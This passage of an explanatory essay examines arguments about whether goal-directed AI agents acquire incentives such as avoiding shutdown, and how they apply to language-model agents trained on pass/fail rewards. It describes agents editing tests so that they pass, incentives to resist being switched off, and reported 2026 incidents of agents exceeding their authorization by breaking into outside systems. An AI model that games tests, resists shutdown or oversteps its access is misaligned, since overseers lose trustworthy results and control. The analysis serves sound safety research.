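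Suppose a robot has three moves to set a dial to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −20 to 20. An ordinary move changes the dial by at most 1. The robot can also use its first move on an upgrade that lets each later move change the dial by up to 10. Starting from 0, it can reach 7 of the 41 targets without the upgrade and all 41 with it, so the upgrade is necessary for the other 34.

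The complete plan "move right by 1 three times" ends at 3, and the complete plan "upgrade, move right by 10, move right by 7" ends at 17. The two plans are equally likely to reach the target, as Gallow's result predicts. But the number of goals that need the upgrade is a better guide than this equality to what the robot will do first.

However, Gallow has a good answer on survival. Having more choices later doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More complete plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if she is equally likely to follow any of them, she will probably play roulette.

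The assumption about random desires is weaker. Gallow supposes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another, even if the two differ by a single grain of sand. Agents with real goals usually value similar outcomes similarly. But his critics can't just choose a distribution that suits them, because what matters is the distribution of goals that developers actually produce.

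Clark argues, without relying on random goals, that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, being shut down before then makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. The coffee model has this structure. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict that the agent will act on it, because the agent must also find an action whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That action may be harmless. For example, the easiest method for a robot with an incentive to stay on might be to bring good coffee.

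Clark's argument also assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in people's corrections. If the robot thinks that somebody might switch it off because the coffee is poisoned, and it doesn't want to deliver poison, it has a reason to leave the switch unlocked.

### Language models with tasks to complete

Current AI agents based on language models usually receive tasks that can be completed, such as fixing a bug in a program or finding a document. Developers often train them on tasks that another program can check, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the same two values that the broom had.

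In this case, the training procedure does the maximizing. Suppose an honest repair passes the tests 90 percent of the time and editing the tests works every time. If the agent sometimes edits the tests and nobody penalizes it, training will make that behaviour more common. The trained agent may still have no goal of passing tests, just as the dog that learned to sit may have only a habit.

Training on passes and failures also encourages extra effort less as the agent improves. One common method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than average. When all the attempts pass, none is better than average, so the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that already succeeds 99.9 percent of the time therefore learns little from most of its attempts. But unless developers also penalize wasted effort or damage, the reward gives the agent no reason to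 avoid either.

Incident reports from 2026 describe AI agents that exceeded their authorization while working on bounded tasks, in some cases by breaking into outside computer systems. These reports count against the idea that a task with an end will by itself keep an agent within its limits. They don't show whether the agents were maximizing a probability of success, accepting the first plan that seemed to work, or repeating habits from training. Giving an agent spare time and resources after it has met its goal would help distinguish these explanations. A maximizer would keep checking its work or protecting the result, while an agent that accepts any adequate plan would stop.
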